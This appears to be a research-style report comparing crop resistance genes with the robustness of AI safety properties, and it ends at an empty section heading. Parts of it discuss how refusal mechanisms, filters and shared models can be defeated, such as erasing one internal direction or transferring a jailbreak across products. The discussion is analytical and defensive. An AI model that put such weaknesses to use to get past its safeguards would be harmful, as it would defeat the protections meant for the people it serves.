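# Single-gene and many-gene disease resistance in crops as a precedent for the robustness of AI safety properties

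## Single-gene and many-gene resistance, and the question for AI safety

Disease resistance in crops is a plant variety's inherited ability to stop or slow a pathogen, such as a fungus, bacterium or virus. Plant breeders have worked with it deliberately for more than a century, and they divide it roughly into two kinds. One comes from a single gene with a large effect, called a major gene or R gene. The other comes from many genes that each slow the disease a little. A major gene often gives complete protection for some years, then fails almost at once when a strain of the pathogen that can infect the variety becomes common, as happened recently with Yr15, a wheat gene against yellow rust. Many-gene resistance rarely gives complete protection, but it usually weakens slowly, if at all.

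Developers of AI systems also want certain behaviours to hold up under pressure. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help with a weapon even when a determined user tries a thousand phrasings. Such a behaviour is a safety property, and it may rest on one mechanism or on many that each contribute a part. The breeders' experience raises the question of whether a safety property that rests on one mechanism is likely to fail suddenly, and one that rests on many to weaken gradually. The answer depends heavily on what "one" and "many" mean, and the distinction is less clear-cut in biology than the summary above suggests.

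### How one gene stops a pathogen

The explanation for the sudden failures goes back to Harold Flor, a flax breeder at a US Department of Agriculture station in North Dakota. In the 1940s, Flor studied inheritance in both flax and the rust fungus that attacks it. Crossing strains of the fungus was practical because flax rust completes its sexual cycle on flax itself, according to *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants* (Pati, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025). Flor found that resistance depends equally on the plant's genes and the fungus's genes, and that these come in matching pairs. Biologists call this pattern the gene-for-gene relationship, and the Max Planck Institute for Plant Breeding Research's *Plant immunity* counts its discovery among the field's breakthroughs.

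Later work explained the mechanism. A pathogen releases molecules into the plant that help it to infect, for instance by suppressing the plant's defences. An R gene typically codes for a receptor, a protein that detects one of these molecules, either by binding to it or by sensing its effect on another part of the cell. Detection triggers a strong local defence. The plant cells around the infection often die, which is called the hypersensitive response, and this stops a pathogen that feeds on living tissue from spreading. Although the detected molecule helps the pathogen to infect, the gene that produces it is called an avirulence gene, because a strain that carries it cannot infect plants with the matching R gene.

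A mutation that removes the molecule, or alters it enough that the receptor no longer detects it, therefore lets the pathogen infect the plant again, even though the plant has not changed. *Concepts in plant disease resistance* (Vale, 2001) concludes that virulence, the ability to infect plants with a given R gene, is simply the absence of avirulence, so a pathogen can become virulent by losing what the receptor detects, without gaining a new way to attack.

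For one pair of genes there are four combinations of plant and pathogen, and the plant is resistant only when it has the receptor and the pathogen has the molecule. With two pairs, a variety that carries both R genes resists three of the four possible kinds of strain, and only the strain that has lost both molecules infects it. This is the reasoning behind a pyramid, which combines several resistance genes in one variety.

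A tiny genetic change in a pathogen can defeat a resistance gene. *Pangenome graph analysis reveals evolution of resistance breaking in spinach downy mildew* links infection of spinach plants carrying the resistance gene *RPF4* to the deletion of a single letter of DNA in the mould-like organism that causes the disease. The deletion changes how the rest of the pathogen's gene is read, and the resulting protein is 219 amino acids long instead of 720. Strains that overcome a different spinach gene, *RPF3*, tend to have lost the entire pathogen gene that corresponds to it.

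Two R genes do not always provide two independent defences. In oilseed rape, the genes *Rlm1* and *LepR3* both respond to the same fungal gene, *AvrLm1*. According to *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes*, the fungus escapes mainly through a large deletion that removes *AvrLm1* and the surrounding DNA. This single deletion defeats both resistance genes, so a breeder who stacked them would be wrong to treat them as independent.

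Gene-for-gene recognition is widespread, but it does not cover all plant disease. It appears most clearly in specialised pathogens that need living tissue and live on one or a few related hosts, such as the rusts and powdery mildews of cereals. Some fungi feed on dead tissue instead, and Pati and colleagues describe how recognition helps these fungi. When a plant receptor detects a fungal molecule, the plant's cells die and the fungus feeds on them, so the plant is healthier without the receptor.

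### Resistance from many genes

Quantitative resistance reduces disease without stopping it. Its strength varies continuously across varieties, from plants that slow the pathogen very slightly to plants on which it barely grows. Against a leaf disease such as rust, it may let fewer of the spores that land infect the plant, keep the patches of disease smaller, or make each patch take longer to produce new spores and produce fewer of them.

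These small effects compound because the pathogen goes through several generations in a season. As a rough illustration, if a variety halves the number of new infections in each generation, after six generations it has one sixty-fourth of the disease it would otherwise have had, as long as there is still plenty of healthy leaf to infect.

Geneticists locate the genes responsible by crossing a more resistant plant with a less resistant one, measuring disease in the offspring, and looking for stretches of DNA that the healthier offspring tend to share. Such a stretch is called a quantitative trait locus, or QTL, and the gene responsible still has to be identified within it. Pilet-Nayel, Moury and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection*, knew of only 15 cases in which researchers had isolated the gene behind a partial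 effect. Some of these genes code for transporters or enzymes of ordinary metabolism, and others code for receptors of the same family as those the classic R genes code for. "Many" can also be an overstatement, since studies have often detected only a small number of QTL for a given resistance, a few of them with large effects.

Quantitative resistance is also nearly everywhere. Vale describes a cross between two rice varieties that were both very susceptible to bacterial blight. Some of the offspring were considerably more susceptible than either parent, and a few were moderately resistant. That spread is possible only if each parent carried some resistance genes that the other lacked. Wheat and barley varieties that breeders chose for a major gene also turn out to have moderate to fair quantitative resistance beneath it, called background resistance. While the major gene works, nobody can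 see how strong the background resistance is, an effect known as masking. Growers find out when the gene fails.

Partial resistance is hard to measure even in the field. In well-isolated barley plots, the most susceptible variety had more than 2,000 times as many rust pustules as the least susceptible. In small, adjacent plots, the difference was 25-fold or less, because spores drifted from diseased plots onto their neighbours. A breeder who relied on the small plots would have badly underestimated the resistance of the better varieties.

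### Vertical, horizontal and durable

In 1963 the plant pathologist J. E. van der Plank introduced two terms that still shape the subject. *Vertical* resistance works against some strains of a pathogen and not others. *Horizontal* resistance works to a similar degree against all of them. The test for telling them apart is statistical. An experimenter infects several varieties with several strains, measures the disease on each pairing, and splits the result into parts:

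disease = overall average + effect of the variety + effect of the strain + interaction

If the interaction term is zero, the resistance is horizontal. Varieties may differ in how well they resist disease, and strains in how much disease they cause, but the ranking of the varieties is the same whichever strain is used. If the interaction is large, the resistance is vertical. For example, variety A might have no disease with strain 1 and 80 per cent of its leaf area diseased with strain 2, while variety B has the reverse. Neither variety is better on average, and the amount of disease depends on which variety is paired with which strain.

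The definition doesn't specify the number of genes, the strength of the protection, or how long it lasts. In common use, however, "vertical" came to suggest a single gene with a complete but short-lived effect, and "horizontal" came to suggest many genes with a partial but long-lasting one. Vanderplank (1978, under the later spelling of the name) objected to part of this, noting that vertical resistance can be partial and that some horizontal resistance seems to be complete.

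Roy Johnson, of the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge, defined durable resistance in a journal letter, *Durable Resistance* (Johnson, 1981). A resistance is durable if it stays effective through long and widespread cultivation in conditions that favour the disease. A gene that protects a crop for twenty years on only a few farms, or in a region too dry for the fungus, has not shown durability. A new gene cannot have shown it yet, however well it does in trials.

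Johnson's definition describes a track record, which is both a strength and a weakness. *Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens* criticizes it for giving no objective way to measure durability, let alone predict it, since people can disagree over how long is "prolonged" and how wide is "widespread". The same resistance can also have different records in different places. Major genes against flax rust did not last in the United States but did in the Netherlands, where flax was a small crop and every field of it was resistant. This left so little fungus that new strains had few chances to arise. Vale gives a range of lifetimes from zero years, for resistance that fails before breeding is finished, to more than 130 years, for the resistance of grape rootstocks to the phylloxera aphid.

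### Three distinctions that are easy to run together

Disease resistance varies in three separate ways: how many genes are involved, how complete the protection is, and how many strains it works against. Textbook comparisons tend to merge these into two columns. In the one by Pati and colleagues, qualitative resistance is specific to certain strains and controlled by few genes, while quantitative resistance is non-specific and controlled by many. This is a fair first approximation, but real cases can combine the three properties differently.

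| Resistance | Genes | Protection | Strains it works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RPF4* in spinach, downy mildew | One | Complete | Five of 19 tested |
| *mlo* in barley, powdery mildew | One | Nearly complete | Nearly all |
| *Lr34* in wheat, leaf rust | One | Partial | General |
| *Pi-f* in rice, blast | One | Partial | Some; failed within a few years |
| Quantitative resistance in barley, leaf rust | Many | Partial | Nearly all, with small differences |

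*Lr34* is the standard example of a single gene with a partial effect. It makes a transporter, a protein that moves substances across cell membranes, and Pilet-Nayel and colleagues list it as active against leaf rust, yellow rust and powdery mildew. Breeders assumed that the incomplete resistance of the rice variety St-1 would last, but it failed, and then turned out to depend on a single gene, *Pi-f*. The same gene can also give complete resistance in one variety and partial resistance in another. Vale notes that *Pa7* in barley protects the variety Cebada Capa completely against leaf rust, but protects three other varieties only in part.

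Many-gene resistance is not always general either. Vale counts seven well-studied cases of it, and in six of them researchers had reported small strain-specific effects. These effects are easy to miss. If each plant gene has a small effect and matches a particular pathogen gene, any one mismatch changes the disease level only slightly, and an experiment has to be quite precise to distinguish the interaction from noise. In a less precise experiment, the resistance looks horizontal. Studies that map QTL with several strains find the same mixture, with some regions effective against all the strains and others against only one.

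The familiar claim that single-gene resistance breaks down rests mostly on cases where a single receptor gene gives complete resistance to a specialised fungus or bacterium. These cases differ from many-gene resistance in several ways besides the number of genes. *mlo* and *Lr34* are also single genes, and both have lasted for decades. Neither works by detecting a molecule that the pathogen can do without, which may matter more than the number of genes. However, Vale reports that quantitative resistance built on several genes with additive effects had never been found to fail quickly, which is a strong regularity even if its cause is uncertain. Johnson later concluded, in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases*, that durable resistance has no single genetic model.

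### What "one" and "many" mean for an AI system

In AI safety, people who look for ways past a defence play roughly the role of the pathogen. The defence can be single or distributed at three levels.

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes those weights, but it does not determine how many separate mechanisms produce the refusals. If they all depend on one internal direction, a single pattern in the model's activity, anyone able to erase that pattern could switch off refusal altogether. If several mechanisms are involved, erasing one would only make the model refuse somewhat less often.

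A company may put a filter in front of the model to block dangerous requests. If the filter is the only barrier, a person needs just one phrasing that it misses to get a dangerous answer. The company may also check the model's answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns of use, and restrict access to the most capable version. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon then has to get past all of these safeguards and the model's own training.

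If a hundred products run on copies of one model, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards in one product will probably work in the others, much as one strain of rust can spread through a region planted with a single crop variety. If the products run on models from different developers, the prompt may fail on some of them. How much protection this gives depends on how different the models are, and developers often train on similar text with similar methods.

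A system's protection can be spread across many parts at one level and depend on a single part at another. For example, a model with one fragile refusal mechanism may sit behind four filters, and five companies with different models may all buy the same filter. Safeguards at any level can also share a weakness, as in the case of *AvrLm1*. Two filters trained on the same examples of attacks may miss the same new attack. Because of such shared failures, in which one condition defeats several safeguards at once, the number of safeguards is a poor guide to the number of independent obstacles.

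The other two distinctions also apply to AI safeguards. A filter that looks for the wording of known attacks is specific, like a receptor for one fungal molecule, and it may be close to perfect until somebody rewords the attack. A filter that judges whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, regardless of wording, is more general, though it may let more through. Both are single safeguards, but the breeders' experience gives no reason to treat them alike. Johnson's definition sets a demanding standard here too. A safeguard that passes a developer's tests before release is like a new variety in trial plots. Its durability is unknown until many people have used the system for a long time, including some who try hard to break it.

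### Earlier comparisons of biological and computer defence

As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare single-gene and many-gene resistance in crops with the robustness of AI safety properties. The parallels in this report are therefore inferences, and they have not received the criticism that a published argument would.

The idea of learning about computer defence from biology is old. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, trace one line of it to 1996, when researchers modelled an intrusion detector on the immune system. The detector learned a computer's normal activity and reacted to departures from it, whereas earlier detectors matched activity against a list of known attacks. Schrom and colleagues mainly compare cybersecurity with vertebrate immunity and public health. They discuss variety across a population, and regret that a few operating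 systems and chip designs run nearly all the world's computers. They are also wary of assuming that more layers of defence always help. Layers use resources and can interfere with one another, and people who know about a second check may grow careless about the first, as when two-factor login leads users to choose weaker passwords.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *R2AI* that an AI system should build up its defences through continual exposure to real and simulated attacks, as an immune system does through exposure to pathogens. They see a limit to the parallel, because living systems can absorb the loss of individuals, but a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI might be irreversible.

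*Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (2018), the work that comes closest to the question of one defence or many, compares how immune cells respond to mixtures of molecules with how image classifiers respond to adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool the program. It builds on a distinction between one robust feature of the input and many weak ones, each only loosely related to the right answer. The weak features are the vulnerable part, because an attacker who nudges them all slightly in the same direction can change the decision. The paper's remedy is to reduce their influence. However, the weak features all feed into a single decision, so an attacker can push on them together, which a pathogen cannot do to a dozen resistance genes that act at different stages of infection.

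## Theory: how fast each kind of defence is overcome

A pyramid of major genes lasts mainly because strains that overcome it are very rare. With many-gene resistance, such strains may be common, but the resistance lasts mainly because they gain so little that they take a long time to spread. Population genetics quantifies both the rarity and the gain.

### The supply of mutants

Any one spore is unlikely to carry the mutation that defeats a particular R gene, but pathogens produce enormous numbers of spores. McDonald and Linde (2002), in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*, take a mutation rate of one in 100,000 as an example. A population of a million individuals then contains about 10 mutants, and a population of 100 million contains about 1,000:

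10⁸ individuals × 10⁻⁵ = 1,000 mutants

With a supply like that, a variety that depends on one resistance gene will probably meet a virulent strain soon after farmers start growing it.

Many new mutants die out by chance before they can multiply. In *Measures of Durability of Resistance*, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2003) therefore separate the appearance of a virulent strain from its establishment. They give the chance that a new strain escapes early extinction as

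1 − 1/R₀

where R₀ is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If R₀ is 2, half of the new strains survive. If it is 1.1, only about 9 per cent do. But 9 per cent of 1,000 mutants is still 90, so chance extinction does little to protect a single gene in a large population. It matters much more when suitable mutants turn up one at a time.

Now suppose that the variety carries two R genes, and that a strain needs both mutations before it can infect. If the mutations are independent, their probabilities multiply:

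10⁸ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 0.01

On average, only one population in a hundred of this size would contain a strain with both mutations. With a third gene, it would be one in 10 million. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* (Bourguet, 2016) gives this multiplication as the reason to expect a pyramid to outlast the same genes in separate varieties. The multiplication applies because a strain needs both mutations to overcome the pyramid and gains nothing from having only one.

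The figure of 0.01 is less reassuring than it looks, because it describes a single generation. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, simulated grapevine downy mildew with 17 generations in a season. At that pace, a population of 100 million would be expected to produce one double mutant in about six seasons. Their formula for the chance that at least one appears within five seasons is

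1 − (1 − τ²)^(N × 17 × 5)

where τ is the mutation probability and N is the average size of the pathogen population on susceptible vines. In their simulated landscapes N ranged from 2.7 million to 13 million. If τ is one in 10,000, the chance is at least 90 per cent. If τ is one in 10 million, the same formula gives about one in 90,000 at most, since a thousandfold drop in the mutation rate makes the double mutant a million times rarer. The simulated pyramids behaved accordingly. At the higher rate, a strain able to beat both genes almost always established itself within 50 seasons, and at the lower rate none ever did.

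Double mutants may appear early but take a long time to do any damage. In the simulations of *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, at a high mutation rate, they appeared after half a year on average but took 14 years to reach a resistant plant and 24 years to become established. A new double mutant usually arises in a field of susceptible plants, where its mutations don't help it and, in these simulations, handicap it. It has to reach a field of the resistant variety before it dies out.

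### How pyramids fail

A strain can also acquire the two mutations one after the other, which is often easier. Suppose that some farmers grow the pyramid while their neighbours grow older varieties that carry only one of its genes. Strains that can overcome that gene multiply on the neighbours' fields, and only the pyramid's other gene still protects against them. Once their population reaches 10 million, a second mutation at a rate of one in 100,000 produces about 100 double mutants in every generation.

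If nobody grows the genes separately, single mutants have no such refuge. How rare they stay then depends on whether a virulent strain does worse than others on plants without the resistance gene. If it does no worse, single mutants slowly accumulate. After 100 generations, a population of 100 million would contain about 100,000 of each of the two kinds. Together they would produce about two double mutants per generation, 200 times as many as would arise from both mutations happening at once.

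Mundt, Cowger and Garrett (2002), in *Relevance of integrated disease management to resistance durability*, note that nearly all models of pathogen evolution assume that virulence mutations make a pathogen less fit on plants without the resistance, although this effect is very hard to measure and the literature offers little support for it as a general rule. Particular mutations may well reduce fitness in this way, but the reduction may not last, because later mutations can compensate for it, as researchers have seen in antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

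Sexual reproduction can also bring two mutations together. If one parent can overcome the first resistance gene and the other can overcome the second, on average a quarter of their offspring can overcome both. McDonald and Linde argue that a pathogen that reproduces sexually can combine virulence genes as fast as breeders can combine resistance genes. They recommend pyramids against asexual pathogens, such as rusts in regions where they have no sexual stage, and quantitative resistance against pathogens that recombine regularly.

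The 60,000 simulations by Zaffaroni and colleagues support only part of this. Recombination helped the pathogen when growers planted two single-gene varieties in the same field or in neighbouring ones. Each variety then supported its own population of single mutants, and the two kinds often met. When growers planted only the pyramid and susceptible vines, recombination made no difference, because the two kinds of single mutant were too rare to meet. The danger that recombination poses to a pyramid therefore seems to depend mostly on what else farmers grow nearby, or grew before.

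McDonald and Linde also tried to test their ideas by scoring 34 plant diseases for how fast the pathogen should evolve and comparing the scores with how quickly resistance had failed. The scores for mutation rate had a correlation of 0.36 with speed of failure. The correlation for reproduction was −0.32, the opposite of what they had predicted, though it could easily be chance. The mutation scores were also crude, with a 2 for bacteria and pathogens with a known high rate and a 1 for all others. These results are weak evidence for any general ranking of pathogens.

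All the arithmetic for pyramids assumes that the mutations are independent. That assumption fails in oilseed rape, where deleting a single fungal gene, *AvrLm1*, defeats two resistance genes. Bacterial spot, a disease of tomato and pepper, is another case. Breeders combined three resistance genes that had each already failed, and the combination failed in its first season. Two of the three matching bacterial genes were on plasmids, small rings of DNA that a bacterium can lose whole. Bourguet lists the conditions for a pyramid: independent mutations, no virulent strains in the population beforehand, no gene that has already broken down, and genes that work in different ways.

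Even a well-built pyramid can fail, and the breeder then loses several genes at once and may have none in reserve. Bourguet points out that risk is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage it causes, and that a pyramid lowers the probability but may increase the damage.

### Small gains and slow spread

Quantitative resistance lets the pathogen infect the plant from the start, so a strain that overcomes one gene out of five already does slightly better than its competitors. Such useful mutants are more common than they are with a single R gene. If one individual in 100,000 can overcome any given gene, a population of 100 million would contain about 5,000 able to overcome one of the five. The usual argument for many-gene resistance, made for example in *Enhanced disease resistance in chickpea and canola via MAGPIE*, is that if many genes work independently, a pathogen has to overcome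 all of them to infect the plant. That would be true if each gene could stop the infection alone, as in a pyramid of R genes.

If many-gene resistance lasts, then, it must be because these mutants gain so little. *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)* argues this for combinations of four or five minor genes against stem rust, which together give near-immunity while each puts little selection pressure on the fungus.

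The size of the gain determines how long a mutant takes to spread. The convenient measure is the odds, the number of mutants divided by the number of other individuals. If a mutant leaves (1 + s) times as many descendants per generation as the others do, its odds grow by that factor each generation. To go from 1 in 100,000 to half the population, the odds must grow about 100,000-fold, which takes

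n = ln(100,000) / ln(1 + s)

generations. The table converts the result into seasons at 17 generations each.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5 | Less than one |
| Twofold | 17 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 63 | 4 |
| 5 per cent | 236 | 14 |
| 1 per cent | 1,157 | 68 |

A virulent strain can realistically have a tenfold advantage over an ordinary strain when the crop's resistance comes from a major gene. If 90 per cent of fields carry the gene and spores land at random, the ordinary strain can infect plants in one field out of ten, while the virulent strain can infect plants in all of them. The more widely a resistant variety is planted, the sooner its resistance is overcome. If only half the fields carry the gene, the advantage falls to twofold, and the virulent strain needs 17 generations to take over instead of five.

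A pathogen might gain a 5 per cent advantage by overcoming one minor gene. If five mutations that each gave this advantage had to spread one after another, they would take nearly 1,200 generations, or about 70 seasons. However, several can spread at the same time, and in a pathogen that reproduces sexually they can then combine. McDonald and Linde think sexual reproduction may also slow the process, because it breaks up good combinations of genes as readily as it makes them.

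### Why erosion is hard to see

McDonald and Linde built a small model to show what this gradual loss would look like. The plant has five resistance genes with equal effects that add up. The pathogen has five genes that can counteract them and carries two copies of each, so a strain can have from zero to ten harmful copies. Each harmful copy lets the strain infect another 5 per cent of the leaf, so a strain with none cannot infect the plant and a strain with all ten infects 50 per cent of the leaf.

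If half of all the copies in the population are harmful, the average strain covers 25 per cent of the leaf. Strains vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points if the genes combine at random. When the harmful share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the average rises only from 25 to 30 per cent, and most strains in the new population look like strains in the old one. A laboratory that tested about 40 strains from each population under identical conditions would usually detect the change, but a farmer comparing this year's field with last year's probably would not, because the weather alone can change the amount of disease by more than that.

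The failure of a major gene is obvious by comparison. A variety that used to be free of disease becomes diseased, and tests separate the strains that can infect it from those that cannot.

This makes the good reputation of quantitative resistance harder to interpret. Vale observed that no such resistance with several additive genes had failed quickly, which is informative because people would have noticed a quick failure. The lack of reports of slow erosion is much weaker evidence that it doesn't happen. McDonald and Linde think pathogens probably do evolve against quantitative resistance on farms. A distributed safety property in an AI system could also weaken unnoticed if developers measured it each year with a small set of attacks whose results varied a lot by chance.

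### Fifty years of simulated rust

Researchers simulate how crop disease overcomes resistance because nobody can run a controlled experiment on several square kilometres of farmland for half a century. In *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018) modelled a cereal rust spreading through about 150 fields in a two-kilometre square. A resistant variety filled 80 per cent of the fields and a susceptible one the rest. Each run lasted 50 seasons of 120 days, and only one infection in 10,000 survived between seasons. The researchers ran ten scenarios 50 times each.

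In five scenarios the resistant variety had a single defence, either a major gene that gave complete immunity or one of four partial resistances. Each partial resistance halved one aspect of the fungus's performance: how often spores infect, how many spores an infection produces, how long it produces them, or how many infection cycles fit into a season (by lengthening the latent period, the delay before a new infection releases spores). The fungus could overcome the major gene in one step but needed five to overcome a partial resistance completely. In the other five scenarios the variety combined a major gene with either a second major gene or one of the partial resistances.

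The fungus always overcame the major gene alone in less than a year. The researchers had set the mutation probability high enough to ensure this, at one in 10,000, so the comparisons with other defences are more informative. A pyramid of two major genes lasted 20.7 years on average, but most runs ranged anywhere from one year to the full 50. Partial resistance eroded by 0.8 to 2.2 per cent a year once erosion had begun, depending on which trait it targeted. By the end of the 50 years it had lost only 19 to 26 per cent of its effect, so the fungus had typically taken one of the five steps.

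At 2 per cent a year, 50 years would be enough for a resistance to disappear, so something must have stopped the erosion. Rimbaud and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off built into their model, in which every gain on the resistant variety made the fungus worse at infecting the susceptible one. In support of this, they found that partial resistance that began at 90 per cent effectiveness lost about half of its effect, while resistance that began at 50 per cent lost about a quarter. In both cases the fungus ended up performing roughly 55 to 60 per cent as well on the resistant variety as it would have without resistance, which suggests a natural stopping point. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the strength of the trade-off in these runs, and the doubts about the cost of virulence apply here too. If the trade-off is weaker in real fields, erosion could go much further.

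Durability was also a poor guide to how much disease a defence prevented. When the resistant variety relied on a single major gene, an average of 37 per cent of it was diseased over the 50 years, because the gene gave almost no protection after the first season. With a partial resistance that lengthened the latent period, the average was 25 per cent, even though that resistance never stopped the disease. With two major genes together, the average was 22 per cent, but individual runs ranged from no disease to 37 per cent. Van den Bosch and Gilligan suggest measuring the extra days of healthy growth that a resistance provides as well as the years until it fails, because a gene that farmers plant in very few fields may last for decades and hardly help anyone.

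In the simulations, background resistance noticeably delayed a major gene's failure, as breeders often hope it will, only when it was more than about 80 per cent effective. At 50 per cent it hardly delayed the failure, and at 90 per cent the gene lasted 11 to 31 years on average, depending on the trait.

The formula for chance extinction may explain why the effect comes so late. At the model's infection and spore production rates, one infection can lead to as many as 30 new ones. Halving that to 15 lowers a virulent strain's chance of surviving its first few generations only from 97 to 93 per cent. Cutting it to 3 lowers the chance to 67 per cent. Surviving strains also multiply much more slowly then, and they need roughly 10,000 infections before harvest for an average of one to last until spring. Background resistance gave a larger benefit in some experiments, including one with the oilseed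 rape gene *Rlm6*, than in these simulations.

### One push against many weak signals

So far, the theory favours defences with many parts, provided that the parts are independent. The weak features that an image classifier relies on are the opposite case, because an attacker can nudge them all at once. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a deliberately simple form of this case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

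In the model, a program must choose between two categories, +1 and −1. It receives one strong signal, which equals the correct category 95 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. It also receives many weak signals, each mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that leans very slightly towards the correct category.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak signals and each leans by 0.03. Each is right only about 51 per cent of the time on its own. Their average also leans by 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average therefore leans three standard deviations to the correct side of zero and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, which is much better than the strong signal.

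Now an adversary shifts every weak signal by 0.06 towards the wrong answer. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in any one signal, but the average now leans 0.03 in the wrong direction, and its accuracy drops to 0.1 per cent. The strong signal is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 does not change its sign, and it is still right 95 per cent of the time.

A cleverer way of combining the signals does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

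p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong signal. With p at 95 per cent, the limit is 19 times δ. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack.

This happens because the strong signal is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. To keep its total errors to 1 per cent, the classifier has to follow the weak signals instead in at least four-fifths of those cases. The adversary creates the same disagreement between the signals in the 95 per cent of cases where the strong signal is right. The classifier cannot tell these cases from the ordinary ones, so it again follows the weak signals and is wrong at least four times out of five.

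Training a classifier on attacked examples helps it withstand the attack. In this model it learns to rely on the strong signal, and its accuracy is 95 per cent with or without the attack. However, it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the averaging classifier.

Whether one strong mechanism is better than many weak ones depends on what the adversary can do. If the adversary has to find a separate way to shift each weak signal, as a fungus needs a separate mutation for each resistance gene, the same average behaves quite differently.

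| Weak signals shifted, out of 10,000 | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 99.2 per cent |
| 2,500 | 93 per cent |
| 5,000 | 50 per cent |
| 7,500 | 7 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.1 per cent |

An adversary who defeats the signals one at a time gains little from the first thousand, but one who can shift them all together goes from the top row to the bottom row in a single move. Many small effects therefore make a lasting defence only when an attacker has to defeat them separately.

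The table also shows that the decline can be uneven even when the attacker has to work piece by piece. In the five-gene model of crop disease, the loss is proportional to the number of harmful gene copies, each of which adds 5 per cent of leaf area. A classifier, by contrast, adds up its evidence and then makes a yes-or-no decision, so its accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply as the total approaches zero. A refusal that depended on many small contributions to one such total might look robust for a long time and then deteriorate quickly.

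Tsipras and colleagues also conclude that any classifier trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data will rely on the same weak signals, so an attack designed for one should work on the others. This matters when there are several AI developers.

### When the features can stay separate

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) later showed that this fragility can be reduced. It keeps the same model but assumes that the adversary cannot alter some of the features. The limit on accuracy under attack has the same form as before, with a higher value in place of p, so accuracy and robustness conflict less. Protecting even a fairly small number of features can help.

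In the worked example, if the adversary cannot reach 2,500 of the 10,000 weak signals, the average of those 2,500 is right 93 per cent of the time. If the adversary cannot reach 5,000, their average is right 98 per cent of the time. But this accuracy requires identifying the safe signals and using only those. A classifier that averages all 10,000 when half are protected and the adversary has shifted the other half does no better than chance.

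In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the way networks learn. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, because the data contain only one reliable signal and it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues study data on which a network can be both robust and accurate, and prove that ordinary training does not find such a network.

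Their data fall into k clusters, which can be pictured as different kinds of cats and dogs, and the network only has to tell cats from dogs. A robust network would have a separate internal detector for each cluster. They prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, instead makes each detector respond to a blend of all the clusters. An attacker can then add a little evidence against every cluster at once, and the small changes add up. A network with separate detectors can withstand a disturbance proportional in size to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The blended network fails at a size proportional to √(d/k), which is roughly a tenth as large when there are 100 clusters.

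The remedy is to train the network to identify individual clusters, and only afterwards to group the clusters into cats and dogs. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained this way keeps its detectors separate and is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. They found similar effects in experiments on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The proof covers only two-layer networks and clusters at right angles to one another, so it does not apply directly to large language models. But it suggests that the number of features in the data is a poor predictor of robustness unless the trained network also keeps them apart.

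### What the models assume

The crop models simplify many-gene resistance the most. Taylor and Cunniffe (2023), in *Modelling quantitative fungicide resistance and breakdown of resistant cultivars*, observe that the great majority of models treat the case in which one genetic change defeats a defence, although pathogens overcome many of the varieties and fungicides now in use through a series of small changes. Of the 69 models that Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Models of Plant Resistance Deployment*, only three include genetic recombination, according to Zaffaroni and colleagues. The models also differ on whether virulent strains already exist when farmers first plant a resistant variety. If they do, the calculation of how rarely a double mutant appears no longer matters, and the outcome depends only on how fast it spreads.

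The rust simulations also leave out changes that help a pathogen against many defences at once. When a variety reduced the rate of infection, for instance, only that rate could evolve in response. A real fungus might compensate by producing more spores, and a strain that became more aggressive in general would offset several partial resistances with one change. According to the simulation study, such traits often vary together. If generally aggressive strains are common, many-gene resistance in crops is less distributed than the number of genes suggests.

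The classifier theory assumes an adversary who knows which way to push every signal, whereas mutations arise without regard to whether they help. The adversary can also change every signal at once, but only by a limited amount. The strong signal is safe only because of that limit, since a shift of more than 1 could reverse it too.

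## Experiments that bred pathogens on resistant crops

On farms, varieties that carry the same major gene usually differ in other ways, such as when growers adopted them, how widely, and what neighbouring farms planted. Any of these differences could explain why one variety's resistance lasts longer. Several research groups have therefore kept a pathogen for generations on plants they chose, infecting each new batch with whatever survived on the last. If the plants share a major gene and differ only in background resistance, a large and repeatable difference in how long the gene stays effective must come from the background.

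This method puts more pressure on a pathogen to adapt than most farms do, because the survivors always return to the same kind of plant. But a few plots or pots hold far fewer pathogens than a farming region, so rare mutations are less likely to appear. The experiments are therefore good for comparing one plant with another but a poor guide to how many years a variety would stay resistant in commercial use.

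### Blackleg on oilseed rape

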